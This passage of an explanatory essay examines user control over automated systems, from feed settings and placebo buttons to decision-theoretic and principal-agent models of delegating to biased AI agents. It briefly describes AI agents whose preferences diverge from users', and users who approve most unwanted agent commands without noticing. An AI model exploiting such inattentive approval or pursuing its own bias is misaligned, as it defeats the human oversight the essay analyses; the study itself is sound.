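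Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch between people's feeds and their values. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but those they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats were slightly at odds with their values. When someone replies to a post to argue with it, the algorithm predicts that they are more likely to reply to similar posts and shows them more. This resembles the case of the visiting daughter and the thermostat, except that here the user was objecting. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Only 149 participants contributed usable data on their own engagement, and the researchers call for experiments to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

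### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Users can also object directly by pressing a button. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested four ways of telling YouTube that a video was unwelcome. For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a Mozilla extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The study collected data from December 2021 to June 2022.

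Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to five groups. Pressing the button did something different in each: it sent YouTube a dislike, clicked "Not interested", clicked "Don't recommend channel", removed a video from the user's watch history, or, in the control group, sent nothing. The researchers then counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one that the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 40,000 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model extended their judgements to the rest. Compared with the control group, Mozilla found these reductions:

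| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube's dislike button prevented 12 of every 100 unwanted videos that a person would otherwise have seen. One volunteer removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos about people who had eaten gas station sushi or 150 gummy vitamins.

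YouTube replied that the study did not account for how its systems work, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). The company also said that its controls were not meant to remove whole topics or viewpoints. That is a fair criticism of the study's measure, since someone who rejects one video about cookie dough may have no objection to sushi, and "Don't recommend channel" is meant to block only that channel, not its imitators. But it doesn't explain why a dislike, which people might reasonably expect to reduce similar videos, prevented so few of them. Mozilla assigned the groups at random, so the differences between them are unlikely to come from the kind of people who volunteered.

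*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a much more favourable result for the "Not interested" button. The study used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking the button removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the home page, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. The accounts were more persistent than most people and had no other viewing habits to confuse the algorithm. A real viewer may click "Not interested" on one video and watch a similar one to the end the next day, so the button may work badly for people who use it less consistently.

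### Newer controls and what EU law requires

By 2025, several platforms let users state preferences about topics as well as react to individual posts. TikTok's "Manage Topics" page has sliders for seeing more or less of subjects such as sport or current affairs. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics the company thinks a user is interested in and lets them add or remove topics. X lets users switch from the ranked "For You" feed to posts from accounts they follow.

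The topic lists come closer to goal-level control than a dislike button does, because users can see and correct what the company has inferred about them. There is still little independent evidence of how much the lists change a feed, and Mozilla's figures are too old to apply to them. Users can also find it hard to judge a slider's effect, because they don't see the feed another setting would have given them.

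Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some user controls on online platforms, apart from those run by most small companies. A platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main criteria for its recommendations and how users can change those criteria. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear.

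Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling broadly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed or a feed of the most popular posts in a country could meet the requirement.

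Neither article requires companies to make the unprofiled feed the default or to ensure that a "Not interested" button works. People who want personalised recommendations that follow their stated wishes more closely may still have to choose between a feed based on their predicted engagement and one that does not profile them.

The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because the apps switched users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen an unprofiled one. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to reach and to preserve it when people closed the app. Thermostats can also end a user's override without consent, but Meta had no emergency to cite as a reason.

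Switching to a chronological feed doesn't remove all of the algorithm's influence either. Milli and colleagues note that people are more likely to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. If someone has used the ranked feed for years, their chronological feed will therefore still include some accounts they follow because of the algorithm.

### The case for not asking users

Platform companies can reasonably answer that users' stated preferences are a poor basis for ranking. People may ask for serious news because they want to be the sort of person who reads it, and then scroll past it. A survey answer about one post is also hard to apply to other posts. Milli and colleagues' own results suggest that following stated preferences could narrow the range of political views people see.

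Platforms also rarely get survey answers or other explicit feedback, while everyone who uses a feed generates engagement data just by looking at it. In Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. A company that ranked only by explicit requests would have almost nothing to base its rankings on for most users.

But low use partly results from how companies design the controls. Most people who knew about the button had used it. Mozilla set out to test whether people would give more feedback with a more convenient button, since YouTube's own options were harder to find. People who have pressed a button and noticed no change also have little reason to press it again.

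Engagement scores, like sliders, depend on design choices, so they aren't a neutral record of what people want. The company decides which responses to count and how much weight to give each, such as 27 for replies. If replies often come from people who are arguing, the company could lower that weight without asking users anything. It could also give more weight to likes and reposts, which Epstein and colleagues found to match people's values fairly well.

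Since most people will never open the settings, changes like these would probably affect more people than another menu would. They need not make the product less enjoyable. In a two-month field test described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared a redesigned feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before. They did not have to adjust anything, but the researchers, not the users, had decided what to show less of.

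## How much control people want, and whether it has to be real

The test of the redesigned feed suggests that users don't always need controls to be satisfied. But in many experiments, people have accepted worse results to keep some control. They have relied on their own forecasts instead of a computer's better ones, done a job by hand when a machine could do it faster, and given up money to avoid delegating a decision. A very small amount of control is often enough for them, and some people seem content with settings that do nothing.

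### Forecasts that people may adjust

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they would make bigger mistakes themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

In the first experiment, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the estimates for them, and they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on how accurate the estimates were. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement. When they had to accept the model's estimates unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could move each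 estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates, 73% did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who could not change them, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2, and these last three figures did not differ significantly. On average, people who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.33 when it was 2. People would presumably stop caring about being able to adjust the forecasts if the limit were tight enough, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not test limits below 2.

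People who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall, mainly because more of them used it. In the last round of a third experiment, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own judgement, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10. Suppose that 47% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest rely on themselves, as in the second experiment. Their average error would be about:

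0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

If the right to adjust raises the model's share to 71%, the average error falls:

0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 ≈ 19.8

This is a rough illustration, because it combines two experiments and people in the last round had chosen their own method. But it shows that letting people adjust the model can reduce error overall even if their adjustments make it less accurate. The adjustments could raise the error of the model's users from 18.2 to about 20.3 before they cancelled out the benefit of more people using it. People who adjusted the model without any limit came close to that, with an average error of 20.25.

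The benefit depends on people being able to refuse the algorithm. In the first round of the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the method themselves, and people who had to use the model unchanged made smaller errors than those who could alter it freely. An employer who can require staff to follow a forecast may therefore lose accuracy by letting them edit it. But staff who can't edit it may like the job less. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments were limited. They were also more likely to choose the unaltered model in the next round (30%, against 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it). Having some control apparently made them more willing to give it up, although the other group had not yet made any forecasts of their own and so had not seen how badly they would do.

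### Replications and a less favourable result

Later experiments with other tasks found increases of a similar size. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 German students predict a share price that averaged about €100. Some could change the computer's forecast by up to €5. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, and let some change the computer's forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

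| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they could not adjust it | Chose it when they could adjust it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | 47% | 68–71% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the study on two websites that recruit paid participants and only partly confirmed the effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, they warn that such results can be hard to reproduce.

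People seem to care most about having a say in the result. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group decide how heavily the computer should weigh market sentiment, but did not let them change its forecasts. In that group, 58% chose the computer, which was not significantly more than the 44% in the group with no influence. With about 50 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that letting people change a model's inputs didn't make them more willing to use it, but letting them choose its training algorithm did.

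Explaining the model helped even less. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants graphs of how the weather, the time of day and other factors affected the forecast. Among participants who had to choose, 64% of those who saw the graphs picked the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that many people did not study the graphs because it takes effort and brings no immediate benefit.

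Sele and Chugunova (2024) give a reason to be warier of adjustments in *Putting a human in the loop*. They used the same test-score task with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, who could get each forecast from an algorithm or another person and knew that both were equally accurate. When participants had to accept the forecast as it stood, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time, showing no sign of algorithm aversion. When they could change the forecast, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

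Participants corrected the worst forecasts the least. They changed 60% of the forecasts that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the rest, and the changes they made to these were smaller (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). This matters for laws that rely on a person to catch a machine's worst mistakes.

Human correction was unlikely to help in this experiment. Participants saw the same facts the algorithm used and got no feedback, so they had little way of knowing which forecasts were badly wrong. They also could not choose to rely on their own judgement alone, so steering them towards the algorithm could not improve accuracy as it had for Dietvorst and colleagues. A user who has information the system lacks is much better placed to correct it. For example, the man whose pregnant daughter was staying with him had good reason to overrule his thermostat.

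### Preferring control to speed and accuracy

Forecasting is an odd test of the desire for control, because the user learns very little from adjusting a number. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy, Zhang and Vogel, 2019) used a more physical task, a game that the textbook chapter *Intro to HCI 20 Automation* describes as operating a simulated crane. The 750 participants could let the automation try, and if the result was wrong, they could let it try again or fix the result by hand. The researchers varied how accurate the automation was and how easily people could correct its results.

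When correction was easy, people remained equally satisfied even if the automation was very inaccurate. Designers who can't make a system more accurate can therefore help by making its mistakes easier to fix. But people strongly preferred manual control overall, although it was much slower and even when the manual controls were very poor. If they had wanted only to finish the job, we would expect them to have used the automation more. A game may exaggerate this preference, since people play games partly to operate the controls, while few office workers would insist on moving figures between spreadsheets by hand.

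Some disabled people may want to operate the controls because they value doing a task themselves more than getting it done easily. Kim and colleagues (2012) compared manual and autonomous control of a robotic arm among people with spinal cord injuries. The autonomous mode took less effort, but the people who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, point out that designers of assistive robots often optimise for task success and low mental effort rather than for the user's sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's surroundings. A robot that does very well on both measures could therefore still disappoint its user.

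Artists who work with AI also tend to like control. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 papers on systems that help people draw, write or make music. Systems with high user control produced more satisfaction, more trust and a stronger sense of owning the work. One of these, a sketching robot called Cobbie, draws only when the user hands it the pen, and only in the area the user selects. The systems differed in many other ways, so control may not explain all of these benefits. The review left out tasks with a fixed end goal, such as writing software, where people may care less about who did the work.

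### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much money people will give up to keep control. The main difficulty is that someone who refuses to delegate may think they would do better themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) dealt with this by asking people how likely they and a partner were to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately letting them bet on themselves or the partner. Based on their stated beliefs, people would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to have the payoff depend on their own answer.

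Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a similar figure using a different method. People could choose a project themselves or delegate the choice to someone else, and they stated the least favourable terms on which they would delegate. On those terms, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been worth the same to them. The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with each option's payments and odds, and asked people to value them without any decision attached. People valued the delegation lottery about 17% more on average, which means they had been demanding a premium of that size to give up the decision.

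At a premium of 10%, a person would rather make a choice worth $90 than let someone else make one worth $100. That premium is substantial, but people should still readily delegate to a system that does twice as well as they do. These experiments involved delegating to other people, so the premium could be higher or lower for machines. Gabi Schaap and colleagues compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in three experiments with 841 people, set in finance and dating. They found little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. People traded control against benefits, and the weight they gave each depended on the context.

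### The effort of using controls

The money people pay for control is easy to measure, but control in real products more often takes their attention. A setting is useful only to someone who finds it, works out what it does and decides how to set it. Even a simple correction can become annoying if people have to make it repeatedly. In research described by Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, Sundar attributes many complaints about automated features to a feeling of powerlessness. His example is a phone that automatically corrects a message and makes the user take extra steps to undo the change. The user can override the correction, but doing so takes more effort than the original typing.

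Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, encountered the problem of effort while designing a learning website that uses AI to select maths or language exercises. An early version explained its choices with a chart in which each dot stood for an exercise. All six students who tried it found the chart unclear, at least at first, and several had not read the text that explained it. One made the sensible but wrong guess that the dots were other students, whose results the website was comparing with the student's own. A student who believed this could easily misjudge what changing the settings would do.

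The students still wanted some control, but of different kinds. Two wanted to pick exercises themselves, three wanted to repeat old ones, and two said they would look at explanations only when they needed them, for instance after making a lot of mistakes. Ooge and colleagues eventually gave students a single slider for the difficulty of the next set of exercises, with a preview of how completing it would change their level. Twelve students took part in the whole project, far too few to show that the slider improved learning, but using it requires much less of a student than choosing every exercise.

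Adults differ too, and Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) argue in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* that designers who let operators choose their own level of automation need to understand these differences, including how well people control their attention. A sensible compromise is to put one or two controls where everyone will see them and leave the rest for people who look for them. In the forecasting experiments, people who could make unlimited adjustments were no more satisfied than people limited to 10 percentiles, which suggests that this compromise would satisfy most users.

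Sometimes a system's makers have a good reason to leave out a control. Lode Encoder, one of the systems that Singh and colleagues reviewed, lets game designers build levels only by painting with pieces of AI-suggested levels. It has no ordinary editing tools, because its makers wanted to push people beyond their usual ideas.

### Controls that do nothing

If a small amount of control satisfies people, a designer might wonder whether they need any. CNN's *Illusion of control* describes "placebo buttons" that do nothing when pressed, such as some buttons at pedestrian crossings and some "close door" buttons in lifts. Ellen Langer, the psychologist who introduced the idea of an illusion of control, told CNN that these buttons have a psychological effect.

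In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online study to test settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. This may be because users can't easily check what a setting does, as with the newer topic sliders. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues), reports that the effect is not always strong.

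Belief can improve people's experience of other systems too. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) describes experiments in which fictitious power-ups made players feel more immersed in a game, and an assistive interface that did nothing made people think they were performing better. These participants believed they were getting help rather than control, but they also mistakenly credited a feature that had no effect.

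Other research casts doubt on whether people are so easily fooled in general. Much of the older evidence that they are comes from Langer's experiments in the 1970s, in which people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, by Klusowski, Small and Simmons, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing between options with identical odds rarely made people think they were more likely to win. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the options weren't identical. Klusowski and colleagues also point out that Langer's tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people may just have liked the one they picked. Placebo controls probably work best when users have a reason to think the control does something and no good way to check.

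### Whether feeling in control is enough

There is a reasonable case for settling for perceived control, meaning how much control users feel they have. People use a feed largely for enjoyment, so a setting that makes them enjoy it more does some good even if it doesn't change the feed. Real controls also let people make a system's results worse. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers investigate whether giving users only the illusion of control over an algorithm would get more people to use it without making its forecasts less accurate.

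Their own results make this look unnecessary. The average error was €13.40 for people who used the computer's forecasts unchanged and €13.52 for those who could adjust them, so fake controls would have reduced the error by only about 12 cents on a €100 share. In the last round of the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did at least as well as those who used the model alone. Designers who are worried about bad adjustments can limit their size instead of offering fake controls.

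Fake controls can also hide a problem from the people best placed to notice it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users often blamed themselves when a feed didn't match what they expected from their settings, even if the settings were random. People who think they chose the wrong setting are unlikely to complain that the setting is broken. The company then has satisfied users and no sign that it is failing to give them what they asked for.

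A false sense of control over a feed may leave someone with a few dull evenings, but it is much worse when people rely on the control to prevent harm. The crew of *Aratere* lost time pressing a takeover button they trusted, and Xcel's customers thought they could override their thermostats until the company locked them. People using AI agents have felt in control while approving actions they did not want. In these cases, users who felt less in control might have looked sooner for another way to stop the system.

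The experiments on adjustable forecasts are therefore weak support for placebo controls, although both show that people can be content with very little control. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants type out a sentence stating exactly how far they could change the model's forecasts, and most still chose the model when the limit was only 2 percentiles. These participants knew how little control they had, whereas a placebo works only as long as its users don't know how little they have.

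## Working out when a system should act, ask or obey

People can be content with controls that barely affect a system, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how much control they need. Designers can instead try to calculate the right amount from how likely the system is to be right, how much harm its mistakes do and how well the user catches them. These inputs are usually guesses, but the calculations show which ones matter most.

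### Choosing by expected value

In the late 1990s, Microsoft researchers built LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. They trained it on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that a user who opened an email would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, based this choice on expected utility. For each option, the program multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds the products. It then picks the option with the highest total. In course slides on interaction design, Mutlu presents this as the foundational framework for systems that take the initiative.

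Suppose an action is worth 1 if the user wants it and −9 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

value of acting = p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

Acting is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.9. Now suppose the system can also ask, which costs 0.1 because it interrupts the user. If the user always answers correctly, the wanted actions go ahead and the others don't:

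value of asking = p − 0.1

Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.10, and better than acting if *p* is below about 0.989, so a system with such a user should ask about almost everything.

Horvitz treats the value of asking as something the designer already knows, so his equations don't show what happens when users answer wrongly. Suppose the user accepts every wanted action but stops only 13.6% of the unwanted ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command. The other 86.4% go ahead:

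value of asking = p − 9(1 − p) × 0.864 − 0.1 = 8.776p − 7.876

Asking is now the best option only if *p* is between about 0.897 and 0.918.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Act | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who stops 13.6% of unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −4.00 | 0.40 | −3.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

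When the system is only 50% sure, it should ask the reliable user but do nothing with the inattentive one, because asking an inattentive user is nearly the same as acting. With the inattentive user, asking helps most when the system is 90% sure, and even then the benefit is only 0.02. If the user stopped fewer than one in nine unwanted actions (about 11%), asking would never be the best option. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%.

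Approval from an inattentive user is even less useful when mistakes are serious. If an unwanted action does 999 units of harm instead of 9, the system should do nothing unless it is about 99.9% sure the user wants the action. Making mistakes reversible helps much more than such approval. If undoing an unwanted action reduces the harm to 1 unit, the system can reasonably act without asking an inattentive user whenever it is more than 50% sure.

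Similarly, when LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing an appointment. Horvitz also notes that the values depend on the situation. An unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, so it can act on weaker evidence. Users could control how much LookOut did on its own, without deciding on each email, by entering their own values or directly setting the probabilities at which it would ask and act.

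The method works only if the probabilities are accurate. LookOut had one narrow job and could keep learning from whether its user opened the calendar. The estimate is much harder for an AI agent that can run almost any command. If it acts whenever it calculates a probability of 0.99, but users want only 80% of those actions, it will lose an average of 1 point per action.

The example also assumes that every question places the same burden on the user and that the user is equally reliable each time. If people tire as they do in Turan's simulation, a system that evaluates each question separately will ask too many.

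### Delegating to a system that wants something else

LookOut's only goal was to give users what they wanted, but a social media feed or a power company's thermostat programme may have a different goal. Economists study a similar problem, called delegation, in which a "principal", such as an employer, decides how much freedom to give an "agent" who knows more but has different preferences. Here the user is the principal and the system is the agent. A system "prefers" an action only in the sense that it will choose that action if it can.

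Suppose a cloud company's software decides how many servers a customer should rent each day. The best number depends on traffic that the software can predict and the customer can't. Call the best number θ, on a scale from 0 (no servers) to 1 (100 servers), with every value equally likely. The software's target is θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias, because the company earns more from larger orders. The customer's loss is the square of the error, so ordering 20 servers too many is four times as bad as ordering 10 too many.

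If the customer lets the software decide, every order is too high by *b*, and the loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.2, or 20 servers, this is 0.040. If the customer decides without the software, their best choice is to order 50 servers every day. Their average loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.083.

The customer can do better than either by letting the software choose any number up to a cap of 1 − *b*, which is 80 servers in this case. If the best number is below 60, the cap makes no difference and the software orders 20 too many. If the best number is between 60 and 100, the software orders 80, which may be up to 20 too many or too few. The average loss is:

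b²(1 − 2b) + ⅔b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

The first term covers the days when the software's choice is below the cap, and the second covers the days when it reaches the cap. With a bias of 0.2, the total is about 0.029. A cap of 80 is best because, when the software reaches it, the customer can infer that the right number is between 60 and 100, and the average of those numbers is 80.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, use this example as a benchmark. It comes from work that the economist Bengt Holmström began in the 1970s. The best cap becomes tighter as the bias grows:

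| Bias | Loss if the system decides | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if the user decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, full delegation is already worse than deciding alone, but capped delegation is clearly better than both. At 0.5, the system would always choose the cap, so the user might as well decide.

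*Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, credits Holmström with showing that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is best to let the agent choose anything within a single range, and shows that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

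Biases can also add up when one system delegates to another. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind researchers have applied principal-agent theory to AI agents that give each other tasks. If an agent with a bias of 0.1 hands the server order to another agent that adds a further 0.1, the customer's loss from full delegation rises from 0.010 to 0.040.

Real systems already have caps of this kind, such as the limits on how far the Texas programme could raise thermostats and how far MCAS could tilt the stabiliser. Caps are easiest to set on measurable quantities such as money, temperature or an angle. The model is less helpful for an agent that runs computer commands, because actions such as copying and deleting a file don't fall on a numerical scale. A single cap also works only if the user knows the direction of the bias. Under the squared loss, harm grows smoothly with the size of the error,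 but an aircraft may tolerate ten steps of unwanted trim and crash after the eleventh.

### Asking a biased system for advice

The customer could instead ask the software how many servers to order and then make the decision. This can be worse than delegating, even though it sounds safer. The software would report a number 20 too high if the customer followed its advice, and 40 too high if the customer always subtracted 20, so it can credibly communicate only rough information.

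In the standard model of such advice, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, software with a bias of 0.2 can convey only whether the best number is below or above 10. The customer then orders 5 or 55 servers, the average for each range. When the best number is 10, the software would prefer 30, which is halfway between 5 and 55, so it does equally well with either answer. The customer's average loss is about 0.061, compared with 0.040 for full delegation and 0.029 with the cap.

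Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a principal does better by delegating a decision to an agent than by asking the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. A principal who keeps the final decision avoids the agent's bias but loses much of what the agent knows.

This result depends on the customer being unable to check the advice. If the software has to show its traffic forecast and the customer can verify it, exaggerating won't work. The result also assumes that the system adapts its advice to how the user will respond. A chatbot that has only learned to be too optimistic would not adapt in this way, so a user who knew the size of the error could correct for it.

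Instead of delegating a decision outright, a user can keep a veto, which is what a permission prompt offers. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the view that delegating is usually better than a veto. In its model, the veto is better if the threat of refusal deters the agent from proposing bad projects and if such projects are common enough. A permission prompt would have this effect only if the AI agent took likely refusals into account and the user refused bad proposals fairly often.

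Users can sometimes get better results by giving a system a few fixed choices instead of a range. Anesi and Seidmann study cases with a limited number of possible situations. Suppose a customer will need exactly 0, 50 or 100 servers, and the software always prefers 20 more. If it can order any number, it will order 20, 70 or 120. If it can order only 0, 50 or 100, it will choose the right number every time, because that number is the closest option to what it prefers.

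This works with three equally spaced options if the bias is at most 0.25, or 25 servers. Anesi and Seidmann compare it with jury instructions. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may want to compromise by convicting on a lesser one. Judges prevent this by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

### When the user doesn't know the bias

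The user has to know how biased the system is to set the best cap in these examples. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this requirement unrealistic for AI.

Full delegation is worse when the user is uncertain about the software's bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average bias is 0.2, but the average loss from full delegation is (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.080, twice the loss with a known bias of 0.2 and almost as much as the loss from deciding alone. The best cap is about 0.72, a little tighter than before, and reduces the loss to about 0.044. An uncertain user therefore has more reason to set a limit, even though it will sometimes restrict a system that has no bias.

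Herrmann and colleagues also prove that someone should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI only if the two agree nearly perfectly. If the person learned exactly what the AI believed and valued, they would have to share its preferences between any two actions. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement.

In their example, a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance. An AI gives the chance as either 60% or 40%, but it is far too cautious, because it always rains when the AI gives 60% and never rains when it gives 40%. If the ticket costs 45 cents, the buyer would always buy it and make 5 cents a day on average. The AI would buy it only on days when it rains, and make 27.5 cents a day on average. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the AI never buys it, although someone who knew that its 60% meant certain rain would want to. But the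 buyer wouldn't have bought it either, so delegating to the AI is never worse at any price.

The AI may also have options the person lacks, or encounter situations the person never would. Herrmann and colleagues call this the AI's reach. A biased agent may be worth using if it can get better deals, and an accurate one may not be if it gets into riskier negotiations. A user therefore needs to compare the problems the AI will face with the ones they would face themselves.

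Users may also be unable to judge how likely different circumstances are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss instead of the smallest average loss. By this standard, the cap of 80 servers is no improvement. On days when the customer needs 30 servers, the software still orders 50, so the worst-case loss stays at 0.040, and no other fixed limit lowers it.

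Adding some randomness to a limit can reduce the worst-case loss. He and colleagues show that the best rule always allows one low default choice, rules out the choices just above it, and sometimes also allows a higher range with randomly chosen ends. This rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the bias is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to about 0.039 when the bias is 0.2. The smaller reduction hardly seems worth having limits that keep changing.

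### Having the final say without deciding

A person with the final say may still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions).

In their model, a boss investigates possible projects and learns their value with probability *E*, while a subordinate does so with probability *e*. A boss who knows the values picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his favourite project, which is worth α*B* to her. The number α, which is at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she can expect:

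EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the boss has time to investigate only 10% of decisions properly, while the subordinate investigates 90%. She chooses the project herself 10% of the time and accepts his proposal 81% of the time. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. She has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only one in ten. If her best project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 60, she gets 10 + 48.6 = 58.6 on average.

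In this model, it makes sense for a boss to approve a proposal without checking it, because picking a project blindly might turn out much worse. But Aghion and Tirole assume that any proposal from an informed subordinate is at least somewhat good for the boss. A user who approves an AI agent's commands without reading them makes the same assumption, and a single command that wipes a drive can do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of many useful ones.

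*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal approval and real authority to AI systems that help managers make decisions. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe their trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager approves every decision.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that has both an AI and a human worker, such as a lorry driver with self-driving software. This time the AI shares the organisation's goals and the worker has different preferences. The AI finds the best option with probability *E*, without any effort. The worker has to make an effort to find a good option, and has less reason to do so if the AI is likely to make the decision anyway.

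Suppose the driver's preferred choices are worth 90% as much to the company as the ideal ones. In a simple version of the model, a driver with no AI always works out what to do, so the company gets 0.90. If the company adds an AI that finds the ideal choice half the time, and gives it authority, half of the driver's effort would be wasted. The driver responds by putting in half as much. The company gets:

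0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725

The company would have been better off without the AI. If the driver keeps authority instead, and values the AI's choices half as much as their own, their effort falls only to 0.75:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

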